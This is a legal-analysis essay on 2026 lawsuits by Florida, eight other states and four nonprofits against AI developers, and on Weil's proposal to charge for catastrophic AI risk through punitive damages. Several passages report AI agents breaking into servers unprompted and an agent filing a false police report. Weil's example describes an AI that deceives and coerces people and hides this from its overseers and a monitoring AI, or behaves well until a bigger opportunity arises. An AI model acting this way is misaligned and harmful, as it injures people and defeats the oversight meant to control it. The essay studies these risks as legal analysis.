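OpenAI can still cite the pause in arguing the motion, as proof that it stops when it finds a problem, and it says frontier training now runs without live internet access. Florida can reply that OpenAI resumed three days after the motion, when OpenAI itself judged it was ready. Courts are generally reluctant to dismiss a case just because the defendant has stopped voluntarily, since it could start again.

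### Why Florida can sue where a citizen cannot

Unlike a resident who fears OpenAI's next model, the state of Florida does not have to show a personal injury, because it has its own interest in enforcing its laws. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), the US Supreme Court described the power to create and enforce a legal code as a sovereign interest, and held that a state may also sue to protect the health and well-being of its residents in general. Florida would therefore have a good argument for standing even in federal court, and Article III's standing requirements do not apply in its own courts.

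Florida's trade practices act also lets the attorney general seek an injunction against anyone who has violated the act, is violating it, or is "otherwise likely to violate" it. The last phrase allows him to act before any harm occurs, provided that the expected conduct would violate the act.

On the nuisance count, a public official does not have to prove the special injury that private plaintiffs usually must. This advantage is smaller in Florida than in many states because one of the statutes the state relies on also lets any citizen of the county sue in the state's name. That statute is aimed at buildings and other places that harm the community, such as illegal gambling houses, so OpenAI may object that a chatbot is not a place. The state has also pleaded common-law nuisance, which is not limited to places.

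Another advantage for the state is that a judge can excuse it from posting a bond for a temporary injunction. A private plaintiff who wins such an injunction in Florida must post a bond to cover the defendant's losses in case the order turns out to be a mistake. According to Florida's complaint, OpenAI is worth over $850 billion, so halting its model development could cost billions, and hardly any private plaintiff could guarantee that much.

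### What Florida must prove to get a temporary injunction

Florida courts ordinarily require four things for a temporary injunction: a substantial likelihood of winning, a likelihood of irreparable harm without the order, the lack of an adequate remedy in damages, and a benefit to the public interest. The state may not have to prove all four. In *Ware v. Polk County* (2005), a Florida appeals court wrote that judges presume irreparable harm, and disregard other remedies, when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power (its power to protect public health, safety and welfare). Florida might therefore not have to prove that a catastrophe is close, which private plaintiffs would probably fail to do.

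Florida would still have to show that it will probably win. Uthmeier failed to show this in August 2025, when a federal judge refused him a temporary injunction against Snapchat because the Florida law he was enforcing, which restricts children's social media accounts, was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). A federal appeals court later let the state enforce that law while litigation continued.

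### Past harm to users and orders about future models

If Florida proves that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves, a judge could require warnings, age checks or a ban on use by minors. The same evidence would only weakly support an order about future models. A chatbot that flatters a suicidal teenager and an agent that breaks into a server have failed in different ways, and a developer might fix one problem without fixing the other.

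OpenAI's approach to safety testing could connect the deaths to the agent incidents. Florida alleges that in 2024 the company moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day, and replaced months of testing with one week. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The state also alleges that OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the control of very capable AI, but gave it 1 or 2 percent. If a judge accepts these allegations, the deaths and the agent incidents could both look like results of a habit of cutting safety work short, which would be likely to affect the next model too. OpenAI would surely answer that its practices have changed since 2024, and the judge would need current evidence to decide.

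The trade practices act may not cover training. It applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as activities such as advertising, offering and distributing. A company that trains a model in its own data centers and has not yet offered it to anyone is not obviously doing any of these. Florida could argue that training is the first step toward a product that OpenAI will sell in the state, but that stretches the definition. Public nuisance law does not have this limit, but Florida would have to prove that the training itself endangers the public in the state. The agent incidents are better evidence of that than the harm to users.

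The motion also asks for more than the complaint. In June, Florida sought to stop certain practices "in the State of Florida", but OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, cannot halt a training run for one state only. Courts are wary of temporary orders that exceed what the plaintiff could win at the end of the case. In *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945), the US Supreme Court threw out a temporary freeze on a company's assets because it dealt with a matter outside the issues in the suit. Florida can answer that it also asked in June for an order to "halt the threat of future harm" from the nuisance, but it would be safer amending the complaint to include the agent incidents.

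Florida's rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so a judge granting the request would have to define what counts as a new model, name the guardrails, and say who counts as independent. A judge in a county court system that mostly hears ordinary civil and criminal cases might reasonably hesitate to do this without a regulator's help.

Florida probably has a better chance of winning a narrower order that bars OpenAI from offering a new model in the state until outsiders have tested it. Offering a model to the public is clearly commerce, and the order would apply only in Florida. But it would not prevent accidents during training or internal testing, when a loss of control could begin.

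### Two months in federal court

OpenAI first tried to move the case from state to federal court. When an individual sues an out-of-state company for a large sum, the company can usually do this because the parties are from different states. A state does not count as a citizen of any state, so OpenAI argued instead that the case raised a question of federal law. By mid-July the case was before Judge Aileen Cannon in federal court in Fort Pierce (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*).

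The fourth count gave OpenAI a basis to argue that the case belongs in federal court, because it relies on violations of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Florida had expected this argument and stated in the complaint that it was making no federal claims and cited the act only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under Florida law. The state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026), by the legal news service Mealey's.

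The federal court sent the case back to state court in September. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the judge found that a state consumer claim based on a violation of federal law did not give the court jurisdiction, and that federal law had not completely displaced state law in the field. By contrast, the judge in the Snapchat case had refused to return it to state court. The OpenAI ruling settled only where the case would be heard. Coverage through mid-October includes no report of a decision on the September motion.

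### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI will probably use the same main defenses against Florida that it has raised in private suits over the Florida State University shooting. It argues that it is not liable when criminals misuse factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It has also invoked the First Amendment. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a widow's argument against that defense.

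A Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), gives some idea of how judges may respond, though it does not bind the judge in Highlands County. A mother sued the company behind a companion chatbot after her son's suicide. At an early stage of the case, a federal judge in Orlando declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech and let product liability claims go ahead.

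These defenses work much better against the harms in the June complaint than against the agent incidents. If an agent breaks into a server without being told to, OpenAI can't blame a criminal user. The break-in is conduct, so the First Amendment is unlikely to protect it, and whether the agent is a "product" hardly matters to a claim of negligence or nuisance. For the agent incidents, OpenAI would do better to argue that no Floridian suffered any harm and that the trade practices act does not cover research.

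### Eight more states

On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All of their attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for teenagers.

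The suits rely on state consumer protection laws. Newsroom America reports that the same approach won $942 million from Meta, although 42 attorneys general had joined that effort. These laws may also have seemed easier to use than nuisance law, since courts in Arizona and West Virginia make it hard to stop a nuisance before it does harm.

Xinhua reported in *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) that some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. This would shift the burden of proof from the plaintiff, who normally has to show that an activity is dangerous, to the developer, who would have to show that it is safe. The German constitutional court would require much the same for an experiment that might cause an apocalypse.

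The effect depends on what a judge accepts as a demonstration. Researchers have no agreed test for alignment, so a demand for certainty would amount to a ban. Developers could probably meet the condition if the judge accepted a detailed safety argument reviewed by outside experts, but that standard would exclude less danger. The judge would also have to decide which models count as self-improving, because developers already use AI to write code for its successors.

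Courts in nine states could reach different conclusions about the same company. They could easily order different warnings for users in Iowa and Kansas, but OpenAI does not train a separate model for each state. If even one court restricted training and its order survived appeal, OpenAI would have to follow it everywhere or persuade Congress to override it.

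## The nonprofits' suit to freeze frontier AI development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking a far broader order than the one Florida wants. Hetzscholdt (2026) describes two requests in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a commentary on the 63-page complaint. The order would bar the companies from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than their most advanced ones on the filing date. It would also bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research toward more capable AI.

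One of the plaintiffs, Public Citizen, is the consumer group that failed to show standing in the tire-pressure case. The others are the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them. They are asking for an injunction, not damages.

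### The five practices

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a news report, lists the practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
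- deploying systems that hack into other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. They base this claim on past incidents as well as future harm, according to a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026).

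Only the hacking closely matches conduct that existing statutes forbid. Federal and California law make it a crime to break into a computer, but the intruder must act intentionally or knowingly, and it is unclear whose knowledge counts when an AI agent breaks in without instructions. No statute forbids a company from developing artificial general intelligence, so that part of the case depends on nuisance law or the general idea of an unfair practice.

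Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the agent incidents that Florida also cites and adds some that involve Anthropic, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. None of these opening incidents involves Google, Meta or SpaceX, so those three companies will probably argue that the evidence is about their rivals.

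The plaintiffs then quote the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk of SpaceX has spoken of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper warned of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, in milder terms, mentioned concerns about misuse and keeping humanity in control.

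Some of these statements are weaker evidence than others. Amodei's 25 percent is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. The plaintiffs also quote Sam Altman as saying in 2015 that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Scientific American article about an earlier suit against OpenAI, gives a fuller version of the quote that includes "I think" and "sort of". Tamlyn Hunt, who wrote the article, thought Altman was probably joking.

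A judge who granted the order would have to define "more capable." A new model might write better code than its predecessor but be worse at biology, or do the same work at a tenth of the price. If each company were limited to the capability of its own best system, the order would also freeze the current ranking, so Meta could not catch up with Anthropic. Existing models would stay in use, although the plaintiffs say these models already violate the law.

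### Why the plaintiffs chose a state court and a business statute

Hunt, a Hawaii resident with a law degree, brought such a claim in federal court in 2025. He sued OpenAI without a lawyer to keep its products out of Hawaii until the company adopted certain safety measures. He argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake, according to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The judge disagreed and dismissed the complaint for lack of standing, though she let him rewrite most of it (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025).

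*OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that when Hunt tried again, OpenAI argued that possible future harms are not an injury and that an order covering one state would not remedy them. The second argument is much weaker in San Francisco, because an order there would reach the people who decide what to train. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the city, and Google and Meta have theirs nearby.

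California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. It has three features that help someone suing over an unrealized risk.

Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a court can issue an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in a prohibited practice, so the plaintiff does not have to wait until the company has done it. A judge decides the case without a jury. The law's ban on "unlawful" practices also lets a plaintiff sue over violations of other laws, often including laws that give private people no right to sue. That may be why the plaintiffs did not sue for public nuisance, since California's nuisance statute lets a private person sue only over a special injury. The Unfair Competition Law requires a different kind of loss, which a nonprofit can show more easily. The companies will surely argue that this is a way around the special-injury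 rule, and a judge might agree.

How a court would apply the word "unfair" is harder to predict, because California's appeals courts disagree about what it means in consumer cases. Some weigh a practice's harm against its benefits, which would let the plaintiffs argue that a small chance of an enormous harm outweighs the benefits. Others require the practice to conflict with a policy that the legislature has already adopted.

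The statute does not strengthen the nuisance argument itself. In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), property owners beside an airport sued over jet fuel tanks that they feared would explode. A California appeals court rejected the claim because fear of a future injury was not enough for a private nuisance, and because the owners had no special injury that would let them sue over a public one. The nonprofits may have found a way around the special-injury requirement, but to get past the rule on future injury, they need the agent incidents to count as harm that is already happening.

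### Diverted staff time as lost property

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers used it to demand settlements from thousands of small businesses over trivial violations, and voters responded by passing Proposition 64. A private plaintiff must now have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" as a result of the challenged practice.

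The loss can be small. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), a company had labeled its locks "Made in U.S.A." although some parts were foreign. The California Supreme Court held that customers who would not otherwise have bought the locks had lost money, even if the locks worked perfectly.

A nonprofit that has bought nothing must show another kind of loss, and the loss must be its own rather than its members'. Under *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), diverted staff time can qualify. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy aimed at doctors who referred patients outside its network. Staff at the doctors' association spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and helping members respond. Aetna argued that the association would have paid its staff anyway. The California Supreme Court held that the diverted time could still count as lost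 money or property because the staff would otherwise have done other work of value to the association.

The judges required that the practice threaten a genuine mission the organization had before the dispute. They also required the organization to have spent the resources on responding to the practice, not on suing or preparing to sue.

The nonprofits have pleaded their loss to fit this decision. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the acute harms threatened by each company's models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). So the loss they rely on to get into court has already happened, although the catastrophe they want to prevent has not. That loss may also be tiny compared with what the order would cost the companies. At $60 an hour, 250 hours of staff time is worth $15,000, while a freeze would cost the companies billions.

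The companies can attack this loss in at least two ways. First, they can argue that an organization that exists to warn people about AI diverts nothing by doing so. That could be a problem for the Alliance for Secure AI, but less so for Public Citizen, which also works on drug prices and campaign finance. Second, they can ask what each group spent the time on. If the Heat Initiative's staff were helping parents deal with chatbots, the group lost that time because of products for children, and it is not obvious that this loss entitles it to stop research on self-improving AI.

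### The same spending in federal court

A year after *Aetna*, the US Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to make the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. The associations said they had diverted money from their other priorities to studies of the drug, petitions to the agency and public education.

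Justice Kavanaugh, writing for a unanimous court, held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and advocating against what the defendant does. Otherwise, almost any group could challenge almost any policy it disliked. As in *Clapper*, the justices did not accept the possibility that nobody else could sue as a reason to grant standing.

The associations had relied on *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), in which a landlord's agents falsely told Black apartment hunters that nothing was available. The Supreme Court let a fair housing group sue because the lies interfered with the counseling it gave people looking for homes. Kavanaugh called *Havens* an unusual case and limited it to conduct that directly disrupts what an organization already does.

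The nonprofits' spending looks much more like the medical associations' than the housing group's. They would have a better federal claim if an AI agent had broken into their own computers, but nothing in the coverage suggests that one has.

The federal decision could still affect the case in California. Proposition 64 took the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law, and its stated purpose was to stop suits by people without an injury "under the standing requirements of the United States Constitution". The companies can argue that when the Supreme Court narrowed *Havens* in 2024, the California requirement should have become stricter too. The nonprofits can answer that *Aetna* interprets a California statute, and that a San Francisco trial judge has to follow it unless the state's highest court changes that interpretation. The nonprofits would probably win that argument in the trial court,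 but the companies could raise it again on appeal.

### The removal puzzle

The companies may try to move the case to federal court, as OpenAI did in Florida, but this step, called removal, would be hard. A defendant cannot remove a case from its home state's courts when the only basis is that the parties come from different states, and most of these companies are Californian. They would need to find a federal question in a complaint about California law. The hacking claims might raise one if they rely on the federal computer crime statute, but OpenAI's similar argument about the children's privacy act failed.

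If the defendants still managed to move the case to federal court, they would want to argue that the nonprofits lack standing under *Hippocratic Medicine*. But a federal judge who agreed would have no power over the case, and a federal statute would require the judge to send it back to state court. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule in *Polo v. Innovations International* (2016), a dispute over an employer's background check. It held that the trial judge should have sent the case back to state court instead of dismissing it for lack of standing.

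The companies' best defense in federal court, that the nonprofits lack standing, would send the case back to state court. Saying nothing about standing would not help, because federal judges have to check it themselves. The companies would also have the burden of proving that the case belongs in federal court, so they might have to argue that the nonprofits have suffered an injury. Moving a case to federal court and then disputing standing can also be expensive. In *Mocek v. AllSaints USA* (2016), a federal judge in Chicago ordered a retailer to pay a customer's legal fees after it did this.

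Hunt had filed in federal court himself, so the judge had no state court to send his case back to, and she dismissed it instead.

The case could still reach the US Supreme Court. In *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), the Court reviewed an Arizona judgment even though the plaintiffs could not have sued in federal court, because the judgment itself injured the companies that had lost. If the nonprofits won a freeze and California's appeals courts upheld it, the AI companies could ask the Court to overturn it on federal grounds, such as free speech. If the nonprofits lost, they probably could not get the Court to review the decision.

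Bot Mutiny found no response from any defendant and no ruling as of November 13. That is normal at this stage, because a defendant has 30 days after receiving the papers to answer in a California court or remove the case to federal court. Neither deadline could fall before mid-December.

### Whether a judge should decide this

The companies have not answered the suit, so the best guide to what they will say is OpenAI's defense against Hunt. According to MLex (2025), a legal news service, OpenAI told the court in Hawaii that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product. It added that Hunt's grievances were policy issues that no court could resolve without "subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests".

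California has its own version of that second argument. Its courts can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would draw them into complicated economic policy or the work of a regulator. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), an appeals court refused to decide whether a health insurer had shifted too much financial risk onto the organizations that provided care. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), another refused to police staffing levels in nursing homes because a state department already did so. Capping AI capability looks at least as hard as either task.

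The nonprofits' best reply is that, unlike the nursing home residents, the public here has no regulator. No California agency licenses AI models, so a judge who declined to act would leave the decision to the companies. A judge could also reject the freeze but order something narrower, such as outside testing before each release.

An article about AI litigation in general, published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argued that courts have largely failed to settle legal questions about AI in time to influence how companies develop it. An injunction before trial would avoid some of the delay. California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning together with the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other, though the plaintiff still needs some real chance of winning. This test is close to the sliding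 scale Justice Ryan wanted in Illinois.

Hetzscholdt thinks the evidence of safety problems is substantial but the case for this injunction is much harder to make. Hetzscholdt argues that the plaintiffs tend to assume people can't control a system they don't fully understand. Nobody can predict with complete certainty how aircraft or medicines will behave either, and people use them because someone has assessed and limited the risks. The criticism is fair, but the comparison also helps the plaintiffs, because a company in the United States needs a regulator's approval to sell a new drug or airliner but not to release a new AI model.

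The separation of powers raises the question of whether this decision belongs to a legislature, even if a judge could make it well. California already requires frontier developers to publish safety plans, so the companies can argue that the legislature chose disclosure instead of a ban. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that judges cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted, but that conduct is not lawful just because the legislature has failed to forbid it. A law that requires a safety plan for a model does not clearly permit every model that has one. The plaintiffs can also argue that the legislature wrote the Unfair Competition Law broadly so that courts could deal with practices it had not foreseen.

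### Free speech and interstate commerce

No one has yet made a free speech argument in this suit, but OpenAI has made one in the cases over the Florida State University shooting. A company could argue that a chatbot's output is speech, and that an order against building a better chatbot would block speech in advance, which courts almost never allow.

The plaintiffs can rely on *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York officials wanted to close an adult bookstore as a nuisance because customers were soliciting sex there, and the owner objected that closing it would stop him from selling books. The US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not apply, because the soliciting had nothing to do with expression. An order aimed at systems that break into computers would similarly target conduct unrelated to expression. The general freeze is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge,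 because it would also stop a company from building a model that merely writes better essays. If a court decided that the order restricted speech, even incidentally, it would ask whether a narrower order could prevent the danger.

A weaker version of the free speech argument is already before the Ninth Circuit. xAI, Musk's AI company, is challenging a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. The trial judge refused to suspend the law, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which also represents the nonprofits in San Francisco, filed a brief in support of the law. A victory for California would help the nonprofits only a little, because a disclosure requirement restricts a company much less than an order to stop work.

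The companies may also object that one state would be governing a national industry. The US Constitution limits how far states can burden interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court read those limits narrowly in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces even though nearly all of the farms were in other states. It helps the nonprofits that several defendants make their main decisions in California. However, the order they seek would stop a company from building the model for anyone, while the pork farmers could still sell to buyers in other states.

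SpaceX has the best argument on this point. The California Supreme Court held in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) that the Unfair Competition Law did not cover overtime claims by people from other states for work they did outside California. SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas, could argue that the law also does not cover models it trains outside California. The plaintiffs would have to prove that enough of the conduct, or enough of the danger, is in California.

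Hunt answered OpenAI's constitutional defense in a brief arguing that Congress preserved the states' authority over AI when it passed the Trump administration's budget law in 2025 (MLex, *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned safety efforts says US states can regulate AI*, 2025). Congress had dropped a proposed multiyear ban on state AI laws. That helps to show that federal law has not displaced state law, but it does not show that Congress approved everything a state court might do with the states' powers.

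### What a freeze would cost

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called an AI bill in Congress a "profound mistake" that would sacrifice American innovation, and said that China would not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States did, according to TheWrap. Both objections apply at least as well to a court order, which would bind only the companies in the case and so let other American developers continue too.

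Suppose that a freeze costs $1 trillion, and count only American lives, at $10 million each. The death of all 340 million Americans would then be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. Under the condition from the Wilsonville case, p > c / h, the freeze is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

$1 trillion / $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 0.03 percent

That is about 1 in 3,400, far below the risks that some executives have described. Doubling the cost would only double the threshold.

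So the possibility that the freeze would not lower the risk at all is probably a stronger objection than its financial cost. If the companies later resume the same work in the same way, the pause only postpones the danger. It reduces the danger for good if researchers use the time to make the systems safer, or if a legislature uses it to pass a law. If the freeze let a less careful rival take the lead, it would not be worth any cost. A freeze might also delay medicines, and at these values 100,000 American deaths from the delay would add another $1 trillion to its cost. The plaintiffs need evidence on all of this, and the executives' estimates do not provide it, because they concern the danger from AI, not the effect of stopping five companies.

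The cost matters more immediately if the nonprofits want an order before trial, because California, like Florida, requires a private plaintiff to post a bond for such an order, and four nonprofits could not cover losses in the billions. They would not need a bond for a permanent order after winning at trial. In California, an order that only forbids something usually stays in force while the defendant appeals, so the companies would have to persuade a higher court to suspend it.

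Settling could also hurt the companies in another lawsuit. Bot Mutiny notes that this suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. If the companies settled with the nonprofits by jointly promising to limit their models, the plaintiffs in that case might cite the settlement as further evidence. A limit that a judge imposed over the companies' objections would be much harder to describe as an agreement among competitors.

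## Gabriel Weil's proposal to charge for catastrophic risk through punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, wants courts to make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe without ordering them to stop work. The plaintiff would be someone already injured in an accident, who has standing and an ordinary tort claim, so no judge would have to decide whether a future harm is imminent. If the accident could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages (damages beyond compensation, meant to punish or deter) for the catastrophe the developer risked.

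*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces some into taking part, and hides this from the people in charge and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants ill and causes each of them $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.

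Weil reasons that the developer probably could not have known in advance that the system would fail in such a limited way. Suppose the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average, more than the developer could ever pay. The expected harm is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The award would "pull forward" the liability that no court could enforce after the catastrophe.

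Punitive damages would cover only harms too large for a developer to pay for or insure against. In Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil says that insurance policies now cover at most around $10 billion, though his paper assumes a limit of $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and raise it for a developer that shows it can buy more insurance. If a developer can insure itself for $100 billion, ordinary damages would cover harms up to that amount.

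### How the formula divides the charge

One model may injure several people in unrelated ways, and some of those accidents say more about catastrophic risk than others. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* therefore gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's kind of injury, and EA is the average elasticity for all compensable harms.

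Elasticity here means how much precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk. Suppose a precaution halves the expected harm from one kind of accident. If it also halves the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If it reduces that risk by only 10 percent, the elasticity is 10/50, or 0.2.

Imagine that half of the expected compensable harm from the drug-trial system comes from deception and half from arithmetic mistakes about doses. Making the system honest would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe (an elasticity of 0.9, say), while better arithmetic would hardly affect it (0.1). The average is 0.5. With N at $2 billion, the expected punitive damages are:

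- deception: $2 billion × 0.5 × 0.9/0.5 = $1.8 billion
- dosing mistakes: $2 billion × 0.5 × 0.1/0.5 = $200 million

Nobody has an established way to measure these elasticities, and N is just as hard to measure. Weil suggests that researchers test the model for particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it, and then the chance that a capable model would take it. Adding up the expected harm from these routes gives a minimum estimate, because it leaves out any routes the researchers did not think of.

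N has to reflect what a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or released the model. By the time of the trial, the developer has probably withdrawn the model, so the remaining risk may be close to zero. The accident can still be evidence of what the developer should have known. Jurors would hear rival experts and pick a number. Weil tells Filan that the jurors' estimates can be rough, as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the award they expect on average.

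The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a stricter formula, which uses a fixed list of danger signs and increases damages with the number that an accident shows. Weil considers the list arbitrary, but he would welcome a formula with inputs that jurors could estimate more easily. A legislature could write such a formula into a statute.

### An $800 billion award

The numbers become much larger when the catastrophe is human extinction. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. If a developer's model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected harm is

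8 billion × $10 million × 1/1,000,000 = $80 billion

(Tort awards for a death tend to be lower than the regulators' figure, partly because they generally leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. Weil would change that.)

An award of $80 billion would not fully deter the developer, because an accident that leads to a lawsuit may never happen. If the chance of such an accident is 10 percent, the developer's expected payment is only $8 billion. To raise the expected payment to $80 billion, the award has to be $80 billion / 0.1, or $800 billion.

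Weil's formula produces that figure only if CT is the harm expected in advance, as he defines it. Suppose the accident would do $10 million of harm to one person. Then CT is 10 percent of $10 million, or $1 million, and CP/CT is 10. But Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the model actually did, which would make CT $10 million and cut the award to $80 billion. The $2 billion award in his drug-trial example also leaves out the chance that the trial would have gone well. If the chance of the accident was 10 percent, full deterrence would take $20 billion.

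An $800 billion award would take almost everything OpenAI has, going by the $850 billion valuation in Florida's complaint. The judgment-proof problem therefore returns, because a developer has no reason to fear the part of an award that it can't pay. In the table, the developer can pay $1 trillion, and the risk of extinction is one in a million in every row.

| Chance of an accident that leads to a suit | Award needed | Amount the developer pays | Expected payment |
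|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $160 billion | $160 billion | $80 billion |
| 10% | $800 billion | $800 billion | $80 billion |
| 5% | $1.6 trillion | $1 trillion | $50 billion |
| 1% | $8 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |

As long as the developer can pay in full, making small accidents rarer does not reduce its expected punitive damages, because each award grows as the accidents become less likely, as Weil intended. The formula stops working this way once the award exceeds $1 trillion, the most the developer can pay. Reducing the chance of a suable accident from 10 percent to 1 percent then saves the developer $70 billion in expected payments, even if the risk of extinction stays the same. The developer might, for instance, train the model never to deceive a trial participant without making the model safer in situations where it could do far more damage. The elasticity terms do not prevent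 this, since they only change how the charge is divided among different accidents.

Insolvency also weakens Weil's argument that rough estimates are good enough. If half of juries would award $200 billion and the other half $1.4 trillion, the average award is the correct $800 billion. But the developer can pay only $1 trillion of the larger award, so its average payment is $600 billion.

A developer waiting for a ruinous judgment might also become more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes how such a company could "gamble for resurrection" by racing to build a more capable model, hoping to earn enough to survive. If the gamble fails, the company loses little beyond what the judgment would have taken anyway.

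### If no smaller accident comes first

The proposal does nothing about a catastrophe with no smaller accident before it. Weil accepts that developers may take too much risk if they are confident that such "warning shots" are unlikely, and that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents may not reduce the larger risk in proportion. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but his own example of the drug-trial system suggests a reason to. That system could have done more harm by behaving well until it had a bigger opportunity. A system that waited like this would cause few small accidents, so its developer might be sued less often than the developers of less dangerous models.

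The AI agents that got into Hugging Face and other organizations' systems in 2026 resemble the near misses Weil has in mind. If one of those organizations sued OpenAI, his rule would let a jury consider how much worse the break-in could have been.

It is less clear whether the organization would have a claim at all. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database without damaging anything, but forces the company to spend heavily on investigation and security. Existing tort law offers no remedy for that. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could create one by requiring developers to take care not to release models that do things that would be crimes if a person did them. Without some such change, many of the incidents that best warn of loss of control would never reach a jury.

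### Why Weil adds strict liability and compulsory insurance

Punitive damages can be smaller if more accidents lead to successful suits. Under negligence law, the developer pays no punitive damages unless the victim can prove carelessness. If victims win only half the time, the $800 billion award has to double. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability.

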